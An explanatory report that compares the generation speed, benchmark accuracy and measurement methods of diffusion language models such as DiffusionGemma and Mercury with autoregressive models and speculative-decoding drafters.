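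Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Diffusion averaged 1,479 tokens per second across its benchmarks, excluding 0.84 seconds of overhead. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 0.68 seconds to generate, or 1.52 seconds including overhead, which works out to about 660 tokens per second. The company promised the quality of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, at five times the speed. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Brendan O'Donoghue, a researcher on the project, said the model could reach 2,000 tokens per second on programming tasks.

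Outsiders who tried the demo mostly saw lower speeds. VentureBeat, another news site, ran Google's suggested prompts and got between 600 and 1,300 tokens per second. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, recalls recording 857. If the demo's counter included the overhead, it would show 857 for an answer of about 1,700 tokens even if the model was generating 1,479 tokens per second. When VentureBeat asked for a video chat interface, Gemini Diffusion built one in under two seconds, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took about seven.

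### How Google timed Mercury 2

Mercury 2 was Inception's first model to write out its reasoning before answering. In *Introducing Mercury 2*, Ermon reported a speed of 1,009 tokens per second on Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. Inception said in a press release that the comparison of Mercury 2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini followed Artificial Analysis's method.

Inception also reported that Mercury 2 took 1.7 seconds from request to finished answer, against 14.4 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. Ermon wrote that Inception tries to speed up its slowest responses under heavy load, but gave no measurements of them.

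In July 2026, Google DeepMind timed Mercury 2 itself to compare it with DiffusionGemma. The developers sent benchmark questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter reports the total time for each request but not how long the model spent writing. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes how the developers separated the two by fitting this equation to the results:

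$$\text{total time} = \alpha \cdot \text{prompt tokens} + \beta \cdot \text{output tokens} + \gamma$$

Here α is the time to read one prompt token, β the time to write one output token, and γ a fixed delay per request, such as network time. The prompt token count excludes tokens the service had already stored. The writing speed is 1/β.

Suppose two requests have equally long prompts. One returns 1,000 tokens in 2.5 seconds and the other returns 4,000 tokens in 7.5 seconds. Dividing tokens by total time gives 400 and 533 tokens per second. But the second answer took 5 seconds longer for 3,000 more tokens, so the model generates 600 tokens per second. The remaining 0.83 seconds of each request was spent on the prompt and the fixed delay.

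The developers fitted the equation separately for each of seven benchmarks. The resulting speeds averaged 600 tokens per second with Mercury 2 set to high reasoning effort and 547 at medium effort. The average was 489 on the two benchmarks they used for their main chart. Artificial Analysis's median at the time was about 987 tokens per second, close to Inception's own figure.

A fixed network delay can't explain this gap, because the equation includes that delay in γ. The developers suggest that the hardware, the serving software or the questions may have differed. Heavy traffic on the public service could also have slowed text generation.

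Their estimate may even be too high. In some runs Mercury 2 got stuck in a loop and produced 50,000 tokens of reasoning at very high speed without answering. Those runs raised the average speed, which is why high effort measured faster than medium.

Google DeepMind concludes that DiffusionGemma is about 2.5 times as fast as Mercury 2. It compares DiffusionGemma on a dedicated H100 with Mercury 2's public service, which runs on unknown hardware. The ratio would be about 1.5 using Artificial Analysis's speed figure for Mercury 2.

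### DiffusionGemma and later releases

In *DiffusionGemma*, published at the model's launch, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) promised over 1,000 tokens per second on an H100 and over 700 on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers. They put the speed-up at "up to 4x". The later technical report gives a sevenfold speed-up over Gemma 4, or 4.8-fold if Gemma 4 uses speculative decoding. Its timings exclude the time spent reading the prompt.

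Willison tried DiffusionGemma on a free service run by Nvidia and received 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 per second. That time includes network delays and starting the script that sent the request, so the model itself was faster. In a test cited in the technical report, Unsloth, which makes software for adapting models, reached 2,000 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX 6000.

Inception's reported speeds have stayed near 1,000 tokens per second as its models have grown. Ermon's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* gives 1,107 tokens per second on "widely-available NVIDIA GPUs". Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, which introduced Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026, gives 1,068 and describes the model as more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and "just as fast". These figures don't show that a model can grow without slowing down, because Inception hasn't named the GPUs or said how many serve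 each request, and its size figure counts all parameters, including any that a given token doesn't use.

Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion is a family of open models with up to 35 billion parameters. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), Nvidia reports two to eight times the throughput of comparable autoregressive models. When Google DeepMind ran the 14-billion-parameter version on an H100 for a single user, it generated 49 tokens per second. These figures can both be right, because the ratio depends on the speed of the autoregressive model used for comparison. Google also ran Nemotron with 16-bit numbers and DiffusionGemma with 8-bit numbers, which Google estimates can make a model up to twice as fast.

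Uno, a model released in September 2026, combines autoregression and diffusion. Liu (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, built it by adding a small set of diffusion weights to an autoregressive model. These weights generate several tokens in parallel, and the sampling method keeps the output distribution the same as the autoregressive model's. The speed-up is at most threefold, less than DiffusionGemma's, but Uno reaches it even at the largest batch size the hardware can hold.

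As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory has said that its flagship model uses diffusion. Inception calls Mercury 3 the most capable diffusion model so far and says it is four to eight times as fast as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two small models built for speed. If so, those two models generate roughly 130 to 270 tokens per second.

### What tokens per second leaves out

The amount of text in a token can vary between models, because models can use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one tokeniser cuts a page into 500 tokens and another cuts it into 600, two models that each write the page in half a second will have speeds of 1,000 and 1,200 tokens per second, although the reader waits equally long. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 use the same tokeniser, so their speeds are comparable. Speeds of models from different companies are comparable only if the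 tester recounts all the answers with one tokeniser.

Answers also differ in length, especially when a model reasons first. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives average speeds and answer lengths for the same seven benchmarks, and dividing one by the other gives a rough time per answer:

| Model | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, with reasoning | 1,479 | 4,001 | 2.7 |
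| Mercury 2, high effort | 600 | 3,882 | 6.5 |
| Mercury 2, medium effort | 547 | 1,222 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, with reasoning | 303 | 7,207 | 23.8 |

Mercury 2 at medium effort finishes before DiffusionGemma, even though it writes at little more than a third of the speed. DiffusionGemma writes about five times as fast as Gemma 4 and finishes nearly nine times as fast, because its answers are little more than half as long. The second stage of DiffusionGemma's training shortened its answers, and the developers acknowledge that the model gives up some of the ability that longer reasoning brings.

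Measured speed depends more on when timing starts for diffusion models than for autoregressive ones. An autoregressive model can show its first token as soon as it has read the prompt and made one pass. A block diffusion model has to finish a whole block first, and O'Donoghue told VentureBeat that a slightly later first token is one of the method's main disadvantages. If a model writes 1,024 tokens in four equal blocks that take a quarter of a second each, its speed is 1,024 tokens per second. If timing starts only when the first block appears, the measured time falls to three quarters of a second and the speed rises to 1,365 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis timed Mercury Coder from the first token, but Inception hasn't disclosed how the model divides up its output, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

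### Who needs the speed

Developers market these models for tasks where a person or a program is waiting for the output. Voice is the most demanding of these tasks. Chen, writing for Inception in *Mercury 2*, says that a telephone agent's language model has to respond within about half a second or the conversation stops feeling human. At 60 to 100 tokens per second, 500 tokens of reasoning take five to eight seconds. Chen calculates that at 1,000 tokens per second, 300 tokens take 0.3 seconds, which is within the limit.

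The two calculations use different amounts of reasoning. With 500 tokens, Mercury 2 would also use up the whole half second. At the 600 tokens per second that Google measured, 300 tokens would take just as long. This leaves little time to spare, although an agent that reasons only briefly stays well within the limit. OpenCall, which builds telephone agents, reports a median response time of about 170 milliseconds with Mercury on its live calls.

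Speed also matters for agents that work through a task in many steps, because the delays add up. At the waiting times Inception itself reports, 40 model calls in a row would take 68 seconds with Mercury 2 and nearly ten minutes with Gemini 3 Flash. In programming, speed is useful for suggestions that appear as someone types and for jobs that support a larger model. Augment Code, which makes coding tools, uses Mercury to condense the records of long sessions and says this cut the wait from about 150 seconds to 27.

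These customer reports appear in Inception's announcements and describe whole products, in which the model is only one source of delay. Octen, a search company, measured a median of 0.9 seconds for Mercury 3 to generate an answer on smart glasses and 2.2 seconds for the full response, so doubling the model's speed would save less than half a second.

Google's O'Donoghue and Flennerhag recommend standard Gemma 4 where quality matters most, and DiffusionGemma for fast interactive work on a local machine, such as editing text in place. They warn that DiffusionGemma brings diminishing returns in busy cloud services and can cost more to run there. In the developers' tests, Gemma 4 began to produce more total text than DiffusionGemma at around 32 simultaneous requests, though they hadn't tuned DiffusionGemma for more than one request at a time. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag also caution that users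 may not get the same speed gain on Apple's Macs, which have less computing power relative to their memory speed.

Inception sells its models as a cloud service at low prices. Mercury 3 costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, with half off at launch. Those prices don't show what the service costs to run, and Inception hasn't published how Mercury's speed or cost changes as more customers share a GPU.

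## Controlled comparisons of speed

Researchers have to run diffusion and autoregressive models on the same machine with the same software to separate the effect of diffusion from those of hardware, serving software and traffic. Two academic groups did this in October 2025 and found that the autoregressive models were faster in almost every setting. In 2026, DiffusionGemma was faster than autoregressive models on machines handling up to about 32 requests at once.

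### Three models on one GPU

Peng and colleagues compared three models of similar size on one Nvidia A800, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The models were LLaDA-8B, the autoregressive Llama-3.1-8B, and Fast-dLLM v2, a block diffusion model with 7 billion parameters. All three ran in the same software library, with the same attention code and 16-bit numbers. The prompts were GSM8K questions, about 40 tokens long on their own and about 920 with five worked examples. The team varied the output length from 64 to 2,048 tokens and the batch size from 1 to 64.

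With default settings, Llama was the fastest, Fast-dLLM v2 was second and LLaDA was the slowest across prompt lengths, output lengths and batch sizes. Llama and Fast-dLLM v2 were about 10% slower with the long prompt than with the short one. LLaDA was about 75% slower with the long prompt when it wrote 64 tokens, and about 50% slower when it wrote 1,024.

Larger batches widened the gap between Llama and the two diffusion models. Llama's total throughput kept rising, while Fast-dLLM v2's rose and then levelled off. LLaDA's throughput hardly changed, and the model ran out of memory at 64 requests with short prompts and at 16 with long ones.

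In these default settings, both diffusion models finish only about one token per pass, so Peng and colleagues also tested two ways to speed them up. Parallel decoding commits every token whose probability is above a threshold. Dual caching stores keys and values for the text on both sides of the current block and reuses them for several steps, although they are slightly out of date by then. Accuracy stayed in line with the original models. These are the speeds for a single request:

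| Model and setting | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Fast-dLLM v2, default | 46 |
| Fast-dLLM v2, parallel decoding | 142 |
| LLaDA, dual caching | About 30 |
| LLaDA, parallel decoding | About 80 at its peak |

With parallel decoding, Fast-dLLM v2 was faster than Llama at every output length, while LLaDA was faster than Llama only with short prompts and outputs of moderate length. Llama's speed must therefore have been between 46 and 80 tokens per second. Llama ran without speculative decoding, its main speed-up, even though the diffusion models used theirs.

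Fast-dLLM v2 kept its lead only up to a batch size of about four with short prompts and two with long ones. At larger batch sizes, parallel decoding made it little or no faster than its default setting, and LLaDA's throughput with parallel decoding fell. Peng and colleagues conclude that parallel decoding and dual caching both help mainly at batch size 1. Dual caching did better than that conclusion suggests, since LLaDA's throughput with it kept rising with the batch size until memory ran out.

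### Why LLaDA was so slow

LLaDA has no standard KV cache, and it gives its best answers when it takes about as many steps as there are tokens. At that number of steps, it does the extra computation of diffusion but needs about as many passes as an autoregressive model.

Suppose LLaDA answers a 920-token prompt with 256 tokens. It makes 256 passes over all 1,176 positions, so it processes about 301,000 positions, counting repeats. Llama processes each of the 1,176 positions once.

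The same arithmetic roughly predicts how much a long prompt slows generation. For an output of 1,024 tokens, the longer prompt increases each pass from 1,064 positions to 1,944. If the time grows in proportion, speed should fall by 45%, close to the observed halving. For an output of 64 tokens, each pass grows from 104 positions to 984, more than ninefold, but speed fell only by a factor of four. This is probably because 104 positions are too few to keep the processor busy, so the short passes were slower than their size would suggest.

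Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* when they compared LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia RTX A6000. LLaDA was quite fast when both prompt and output were short, but its running time rose steeply as the output grew. Their roofline analysis estimates that memory limits LLaDA's speed on texts of up to about 128 tokens, and arithmetic limits it on longer texts.

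Kim and colleagues then made LLaDA write in blocks with an approximate cache. This cut its running time by a factor of two to three and preserved its accuracy, but it was still slower than Llama because it finished only one token per step. They also tested larger batches on an Nvidia A100, with prompts and outputs of 128 tokens. Llama's throughput scaled well up to 16 requests, while that of the block-wise LLaDA levelled off at around eight and was much lower.

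Both studies found the same ranking, and both found that autoregressive models have the advantage in large batches. A cache alone wasn't enough in either study. The remedy in both is to finish more tokens per step, which Kim and colleagues consider the most important change for open diffusion models.

Another approach is to reduce the computation in each pass. In *DiffuMamba*, Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues (2026) replaced attention with Mamba, a mechanism whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. On long texts, their model reached up to 8.2 times the throughput of a comparable diffusion model with attention. The largest model they tested has 1.3 billion parameters, about a sixth of LLaDA's size.

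### DiffusionGemma and the crossover at 32 requests

Unlike LLaDA, DiffusionGemma caches finished canvases and finishes about 20 tokens per pass. Google DeepMind compared it with Gemma 4 on one H100, using 8-bit numbers for both models. Each prompt was 4,096 tokens from PG-19, a collection of books, and each reply was 1,024 tokens. Gemma 4 ran with and without speculative decoding.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 as the number of simultaneous requests increases, measuring both the speed each user gets and the machine's total output. It reports that DiffusionGemma led on both measures until about 32 requests, beyond which Gemma 4 began to gain the advantage in total output.

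DiffusionGemma must eventually lose its speed advantage as the number of simultaneous requests grows, because it does more arithmetic for each finished token. It processes every position in a canvas about 13 times, including the pass that stores the canvas. Gemma 4 with speculative decoding checks five positions per pass, four of them drafted tokens, and finishes 1.4 tokens on average. It therefore processes about 3.6 positions per finished token, not counting the drafter's work. DiffusionGemma's extra arithmetic starts to slow it down once there are enough requests to keep the processor busy.

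Fast-dLLM v2 lost its lead at two to four requests, so 32 is a big improvement. Most of the improvement probably comes from the higher number of tokens per pass. The mixture-of-experts design may also help. A canvas uses about 84 experts per layer, so each active expert handles only about 24 of the 256 positions, and the system can serve more users before arithmetic becomes the limit. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, a single canvas already applies each weight to 256 positions.

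The developers reply that they hadn't optimised DiffusionGemma for more than one request at a time, and that its low-level GPU routines weren't the best ones for large batches. They expect that limiting the sampler's calculations to the most likely tokens would make large batches significantly faster, with little effect on quality. They add that in long conversations, much of the time is spent reading each user's cache, which DiffusionGemma does far less often because it makes fewer passes.

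Both points are plausible, and the crossover could well move above 32. But the developers haven't published a tuned version of the test, and they leave testing under realistic traffic to future work. Gemma 4 could also have used a better drafter.

### Diffusion as a drafter

In speculative decoding, the main model keeps a draft only up to the first word that differs from what it would have written. Suppose the text so far is "The", and the main model would continue "ferry waits because the tide is low". The drafter proposes "ferry waits because of tide is low". The main model keeps the first three words, replaces "of" with "the", and discards "tide is low", even though those words match its own continuation. One pass of the main model has produced four words.

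The average time per token is

$$L = \frac{T_{\text{draft}} + T_{\text{verify}}}{\tau}$$

where $T_{\text{draft}}$ is the time to make the draft, $T_{\text{verify}}$ the time to check it, and $\tau$ the average number of tokens gained, including the one the main model adds. An autoregressive drafter makes one pass per token, so a draft twice as long takes twice as long to write. Developers therefore keep such drafters very small, which limits how well they can guess.

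A diffusion drafter can write the whole draft in one pass. The drafter in *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) has only five layers. It starts with one known token followed by 15 blanks, which it fills all at once.

Given only the text, a model this small guesses poorly, and it produced speed-ups of only about two to three times. DFlash therefore also takes the outputs of five of the main model's layers, compresses them, and supplies them to every layer of the drafter as extra keys and values. These outputs already contain information about words the main model is likely to write later.

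Predicting words separately does little harm here. If the drafter proposes "Mexico York", the main model can accept "Mexico" and replace "York" with "City". The mistake reduces how much of the draft is accepted, but it doesn't appear in the final text.

On two Qwen3 models, DFlash made generation 4.9 times as fast on average when the models always chose the most likely token. This was 2.4 times the speed-up from EAGLE-3, a leading autoregressive drafter, with the same number of draft tokens. With written reasoning on, DFlash still made generation about 4.5 times as fast.

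DFlash also helps when the machine is handling many requests at once, though by a smaller factor. On an Nvidia B200, it raised Qwen3-8B's throughput on mathematics problems from 230 to 1,175 tokens per second with one request (5.1-fold), and from 5,694 to 16,076 with 32 simultaneous requests (2.8-fold). In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B at 32 requests, the system ran slower using EAGLE-3 with 60 draft tokens than it did without a drafter.

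Making the drafter even faster would speed up the system only slightly. *DScale* (2026) measured where DFlash spends its GPU time with 16 simultaneous requests and found 83.3% in the main model's checks and 10.9% in drafting, so the system would be only about 12% faster if drafting took no time. Larger gains have to come from faster checks or longer accepted drafts. *Accelerating Speculative Decoding with Block Diffusion Draft Trees* (2026) tries to lengthen accepted drafts by taking several possible continuations from a single diffusion pass and having the main model check them together.

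The main advantage of using a diffusion drafter over a full diffusion model is that the main model's text doesn't change. *DynaDFlash* (2026) explains that the output is the same as in ordinary greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most likely token. If the model samples at random, a different acceptance rule preserves its probabilities. The drafter can therefore affect how quickly a chain of thought appears but not its content, and a monitor can read it just as it would one from the main model alone.

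### How strong was Gemma 4's drafter?

DiffusionGemma's 4.8-fold lead over Gemma 4 with speculative decoding depends on how good the drafter is. Gemma 4 finished only 1.40 tokens per pass with Google's own drafter, which uses multi-token prediction (MTP), and drafts of four tokens. The same technical report says speculative decoding can reach 3 to 6 tokens per pass with drafts of eight tokens, and uses that range when it compares the methods in general.

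The choice of prompts also favoured DiffusionGemma. The developers measured Gemma 4 with MTP at 303 tokens per second on SPEED-Bench, a test set for speculative decoding that includes roleplay and creative writing as well as code. DiffusionGemma's average of about 20 tokens per pass comes from seven benchmarks that are mostly mathematics and code, which are easier to predict. A difference in prompts probably also explains why Gemma 4 became 1.49 times as fast while finishing only 1.40 tokens per pass. With the same prompts, the speedup shouldn't exceed the number of tokens per pass, because a pass that checks a draft takes at least as long as an ordinary one.

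An outside test suggests that Google's measurement of MTP's speed was reasonable. In *Benchmarking Gemma 4 MTP vs DFlash on a Single H100*, a test by the cloud company Jarvislabs, Ingle (2026) ran the same Gemma 4 model on SPEED-Bench. For a single request, the model wrote 177 tokens per second without a drafter, 264 with MTP and 306 with DFlash. The speed-up from MTP was again 1.49-fold, even though Ingle used drafts of eight tokens.

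DFlash's speedup depended heavily on the type of prompt. On the dense Gemma 4 31B, it averaged 3.7-fold for coding but only 1.4-fold for roleplay across batch sizes from 1 to 16.

A newer drafter, DSpark, does better on mathematics. It extends the DFlash design so that each guess can depend on earlier guesses in the same draft. According to the model card *Gemma-4 26B-A4B DSpark*, it raised the speed of the same Gemma 4 model from 233 to 566 tokens per second on a B200. It gained about 4.0 tokens per check, within the range of 3 to 6.

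The speed-up was only 2.4-fold because each round of drafting and checking took about 1.6 times as long as an ordinary pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, checking several tokens means reading the weights of more experts, which also slows DiffusionGemma's passes. Dense models gain more. *Gemma 4 31B it DFlash*, from DFlash's developer, z-lab, reports a speed-up of up to 5.8-fold on the dense Gemma 4.

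Chen and colleagues also tested DFlash on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model similar in size to Gemma 4 26B A4B. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, DFlash raised the model's speed from 229 to 802 tokens per second for a single request.

Applying each of these speed-ups to the 204 tokens per second that Gemma 4 writes without a drafter gives a rough idea of how far a better drafter would narrow the gap:

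| Drafter and test | Speed-up | Gemma 4 at that speed-up | DiffusionGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTP, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* | 1.5× | 303 | 4.8× |
| DFlash on mixed prompts, Ingle | 1.7× | 353 | 4.1× |
| DSpark on mathematics, *Gemma-4 26B-A4B DSpark* | 2.4× | 496 | 2.9× |
| DFlash on code with Qwen3-Coder, Chen and colleagues | 3.5× | 714 | 2.0× |

These are estimates, because the tests used different GPUs and prompts, and the last row assumes that Gemma 4 would gain as much as another model did. That row also somewhat understates DiffusionGemma's lead, because the model is faster than its average on easy code. On HumanEval it writes 1,838 tokens per second, which would make its lead 2.6-fold. For mathematics and code, a lead of two to three times over a well-chosen drafter seems more realistic than 4.8 times. That is still a considerable lead for a single user, but Gemma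 4 with a drafter gives the same answers as Gemma 4 alone, and DiffusionGemma does not.

A stronger drafter would probably also lower the crossover. At 16 requests, Ingle measured a total throughput of 975 tokens per second for plain Gemma 4, 1,808 with MTP and 1,957 with DFlash. DFlash's 8% gain over MTP wouldn't move the crossover far. On Qwen3-Coder, however, DFlash tripled throughput even at 32 requests, and a gain that large on Gemma 4 could move the crossover well below 32.

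### One network that drafts and checks

A separate drafter is unnecessary if the main model can do diffusion itself. In *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026) trained a single network that can write left to right like an ordinary autoregressive model, refine blocks by diffusion, or combine the two in a mode they call self-speculation. In this mode, the network fills a row of blanks in one diffusion pass, then checks the draft in a second, autoregressive pass. As with DFlash, it keeps the draft up to the first disagreement and adds one token from the checking pass.

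In one series of experiments, adding the autoregressive objective to diffusion training raised the diffusion mode's average score on coding and mathematics from 62.8 to 70.3. In the finished 8-billion-parameter model, the three modes perform almost equally well, averaging 63.6 over ten benchmarks in autoregressive mode, 63.2 with diffusion and 62.8 with self-speculation. Fu and colleagues attribute the small difference between autoregressive mode and self-speculation to numerical differences in how the GPU runs the two.

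The paper reports 2.57 tokens per pass for diffusion and 5.99 for self-speculation. The second figure appears to count a draft and its check as one pass. For another test, the paper gives 6.82 tokens per round of self-speculation but only 3.41 per pass, because each round takes two passes. On that basis, 5.99 would be about 3.0 tokens per pass, not much more than diffusion. The measured speed fits the lower count better. On an Nvidia GB200, self-speculation was up to 3.3 times as fast as the autoregressive mode for a single request, or about four times as fast with specially optimised code, at 1,015 tokens per second.

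This also affects Google's comparison with Nemotron. Google measured 49 tokens per second for the 14-billion-parameter version running in diffusion mode, which finished 1.79 tokens per pass. Google didn't report a speed for self-speculation, the mode Fu and colleagues recommend for fast generation at low load.

Fu and colleagues also estimated how fast the diffusion mode could be with a perfect sampler. They first had the model fill each block of 32 positions one token at a time, then searched for the largest groups of tokens it could have committed together without changing the text. This gave 6.02 tokens per pass, 76.5% more than self-speculation on the same prompts. A real sampler can't use this method because it requires knowing the finished text in advance, but the result shows that the model's predictions allow about twice as many tokens per pass as its confidence-based sampler commits.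 A small sampler trained to recognise which predictions were already correct achieved part of this gain, committing about 1.3 times as many tokens per pass as the confidence-based sampler at the same accuracy.

Fu and colleagues recommend the autoregressive mode for busy servers, which agrees with what both 2025 studies found for large batches. DiffusionGemma can also write left to right, and its developers suggest choosing the mode for each request based on how quickly the user needs an answer and how hard the task is.

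## Whether the speed holds on reasoning tasks

On hard problems, DiffusionGemma gives more wrong answers than Gemma 4. Its answers are also shorter, so tokens per second alone don't show how long a user waits for a correct answer. A fairer test compares the time each model needs to reach similar accuracy.

### Scores on hard problems

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares several models on the same benchmarks, including three especially hard ones: AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

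| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, with reasoning | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 | 4,001 |
| DiffusionGemma, without | 50.8 | 64.6 | 60.6 | 1,512 | 829 |
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 | 7,207 |
| Gemma 4, without | 80.0 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 303 | 1,816 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 | 4,371 |
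| Mercury 2, high effort | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 | 3,882 |
| Mercury 2, medium effort | 82.5 | 66.7 | 74.9 | 547 | 1,222 |

"With reasoning" means the model writes a separate reasoning trace before its answer. Gemma 4 uses speculative decoding here. The speeds and lengths are averages over seven benchmarks: these three, MGSM (school mathematics in several languages), and the coding sets HumanEval, LBPP and Natural2Code.

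With reasoning on, DiffusionGemma scores 19 points below Gemma 4 on AIME, 9 below on GPQA Diamond and 8 below on LiveCodeBench. Gemma 4 without reasoning also beats DiffusionGemma with reasoning on all three, though by only half a point on GPQA Diamond.

Mercury 2 shows that a diffusion model can do well at competition mathematics. It scored slightly higher than Gemma 4 on AIME, although the difference is only about one of the competition's 30 problems a year. Google DeepMind's results for Mercury 2 are also higher than the 73.6 on GPQA and 67.3 on LiveCodeBench that Inception reported in its Business Wire press release. Mercury 2's size is unknown, so its scores don't show how much accuracy a model loses by using diffusion. The best comparison for that is between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, because DiffusionGemma started as a copy of Gemma 4.

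Mercury 2 scored 79.1 at high effort on Natural2Code, one of Google's private test sets, much lower than DiffusionGemma's 94.0. Some of its looping runs were on this test, which may explain part of the difference. On HiddenMath, another private set, Mercury 2 scored 82.7, about two points more than DiffusionGemma.

LLaDA 2.1 Flash, an open model with 100 billion parameters, solved 80% of the AIME competition problems but only 45% of GSM8K and 6.8% of MGSM. GSM8K and MGSM are easier than AIME, so the low scores probably come partly from the format of the model's answers or from the test setup. The model needed eight Nvidia B200 processors to reach 375 tokens per second.

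Gemini Diffusion is older and much weaker at reasoning. Google DeepMind reported on its 2025 launch page that the model scored 40.4% on GPQA Diamond, against 56.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and 23.3% on AIME 2025, against 20.0% for Flash-Lite.

### The wait for an equally good answer

The table below averages each model's scores over the seven benchmarks and divides its average answer length by its average speed.

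| Model | Mean score | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 89.3 | 23.8 |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 86.4 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4, without reasoning | 83.9 | 6.0 |
| Mercury 2, medium effort | 81.4 | 2.2 |
| DiffusionGemma, with reasoning | 80.8 | 2.7 |
| DiffusionGemma, without reasoning | 72.6 | 0.5 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | 59.7 | 11.7 |

If both models reason first, DiffusionGemma finishes nearly nine times as fast as Gemma 4, but its mean score is 8.5 points lower. With reasoning turned off, Gemma 4 takes about 6 seconds and still scores 3 points higher than DiffusionGemma does with reasoning, leading on all seven benchmarks except LBPP. At comparable quality, DiffusionGemma is therefore about twice as fast, although it writes nearly five times as many tokens per second.

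Gemma 4 does this well without a reasoning trace partly because it still writes 1,816 tokens per answer on average, more than twice as many as DiffusionGemma in the same mode. It probably works through many of the problems in the answer itself.

These times are approximate because dividing one average by another isn't the same as averaging the time for each answer. The developers also measured DiffusionGemma's times directly, and the mean over the seven benchmarks is 2.9 seconds, compared with 2.7 from dividing the averages. They didn't publish direct measurements for Gemma 4, and they measured its speed on a different set of prompts. None of these times include reading the prompt.

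A better drafter would shrink DiffusionGemma's lead further. If Gemma 4 gained as much from DSpark on all seven benchmarks as it did on mathematics, it would write about 500 tokens per second and finish in 3.7 seconds without reasoning. Gemma 4 would take about 2.5 seconds, eliminating the lead, if it got the 3.5-fold speed-up that DFlash achieved on code with a similar model.

DiffusionGemma's advantage is clearest when the time limit is very short. Without reasoning, it finishes in about half a second. Gemma 4 could write only about 170 tokens in that time, so an application that has to respond that quickly can't use its longer answers, however good they are.

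Mercury 2 at medium effort is slightly more accurate and slightly faster than DiffusionGemma with reasoning. But Mercury 2's times come from a public service and leave out the fixed delay per request.

Inception has released two stronger models since these tests. Ermon described Mercury 2.5 as 40% more intelligent than Mercury 2. Inception says that Mercury 3 matches or beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in quality at four to eight times their speed. That would be a much larger lead at equal quality than DiffusionGemma's, but the comparison is in tokens per second, so the lead would shrink if Mercury 3 wrote longer answers. One customer, the web-agent company TinyFish, reported that on 50 web navigation tasks, Mercury 3 used about as many tokens as a frontier model and completed half of the tasks.

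### Harder tasks take more steps

On easy tasks, DiffusionGemma keeps its full speed advantage because it loses almost no accuracy. It scored 96.3 on GSM8K with reasoning and 95.8 without, while Gemma 4 scored 96.7 and 96.4. *Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (2026) found a similarly small gap in a separate test of 500 GSM8K questions, where DiffusionGemma scored 96.4% and the larger Gemma 4 31B scored 96.6%.

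Judging other models' answers is another task of this kind. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six models score answers one at a time, then checked whether the answer each model scored higher in a pair was the one human annotators preferred. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, DiffusionGemma scored 0.32 and Gemma 4 scored 0.30, and DiffusionGemma ran five to seven times as fast as Gemma 4. The annotators agreed with one another about as often as they agreed with DiffusionGemma, so a better model probably could not have scored much higher on this task.

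DiffusionGemma slows down as tasks get harder. The figures below are for DiffusionGemma with reasoning, and the steps are denoising steps per canvas:

| Benchmark | Steps | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.1 | 1,866 | 883 | 0.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 12.6 | 1,365 | 6,445 | 4.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.8 | 1,278 | 7,534 | 5.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 15.1 | 1,208 | 5,647 | 4.7 |
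| Codeforces | 17.1 | 951 | 11,622 | 12.2 |

DiffusionGemma takes 26 times as long to write a Codeforces answer as a GSM8K answer, mostly because the Codeforces answer has 13 times as many tokens. The model also writes them at half the speed. It finishes fewer tokens per pass (15 instead of 23), and each pass takes longer because it attends to more earlier text.

Even on Codeforces, DiffusionGemma writes about three times as many tokens per second as Gemma 4 does on average. The extra steps therefore explain only a small part of the drop in its lead from fivefold to twofold. Most of the drop comes from DiffusionGemma's lower accuracy, because it has to write a long reasoning trace to approach the score that Gemma 4 reaches without one.

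Harder tasks don't always take more steps. DiffusionGemma took 11.9 steps per canvas on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and scored 47.6. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting and other instructions, it took 13.0 steps and scored 97.4. The model takes more steps when text is hard to predict, but that may not be the text where it makes mistakes.

The developers use two prompts that ask for 20 binary digits to illustrate how dependence between digits affects the number of steps. In one, the model applies a rule to a string in the prompt, so it can work out all the digits independently, and it finished in 4 steps. In the other, it applies the same rule to the last two digits it has written, so each digit depends on earlier ones, and it took 7 steps.

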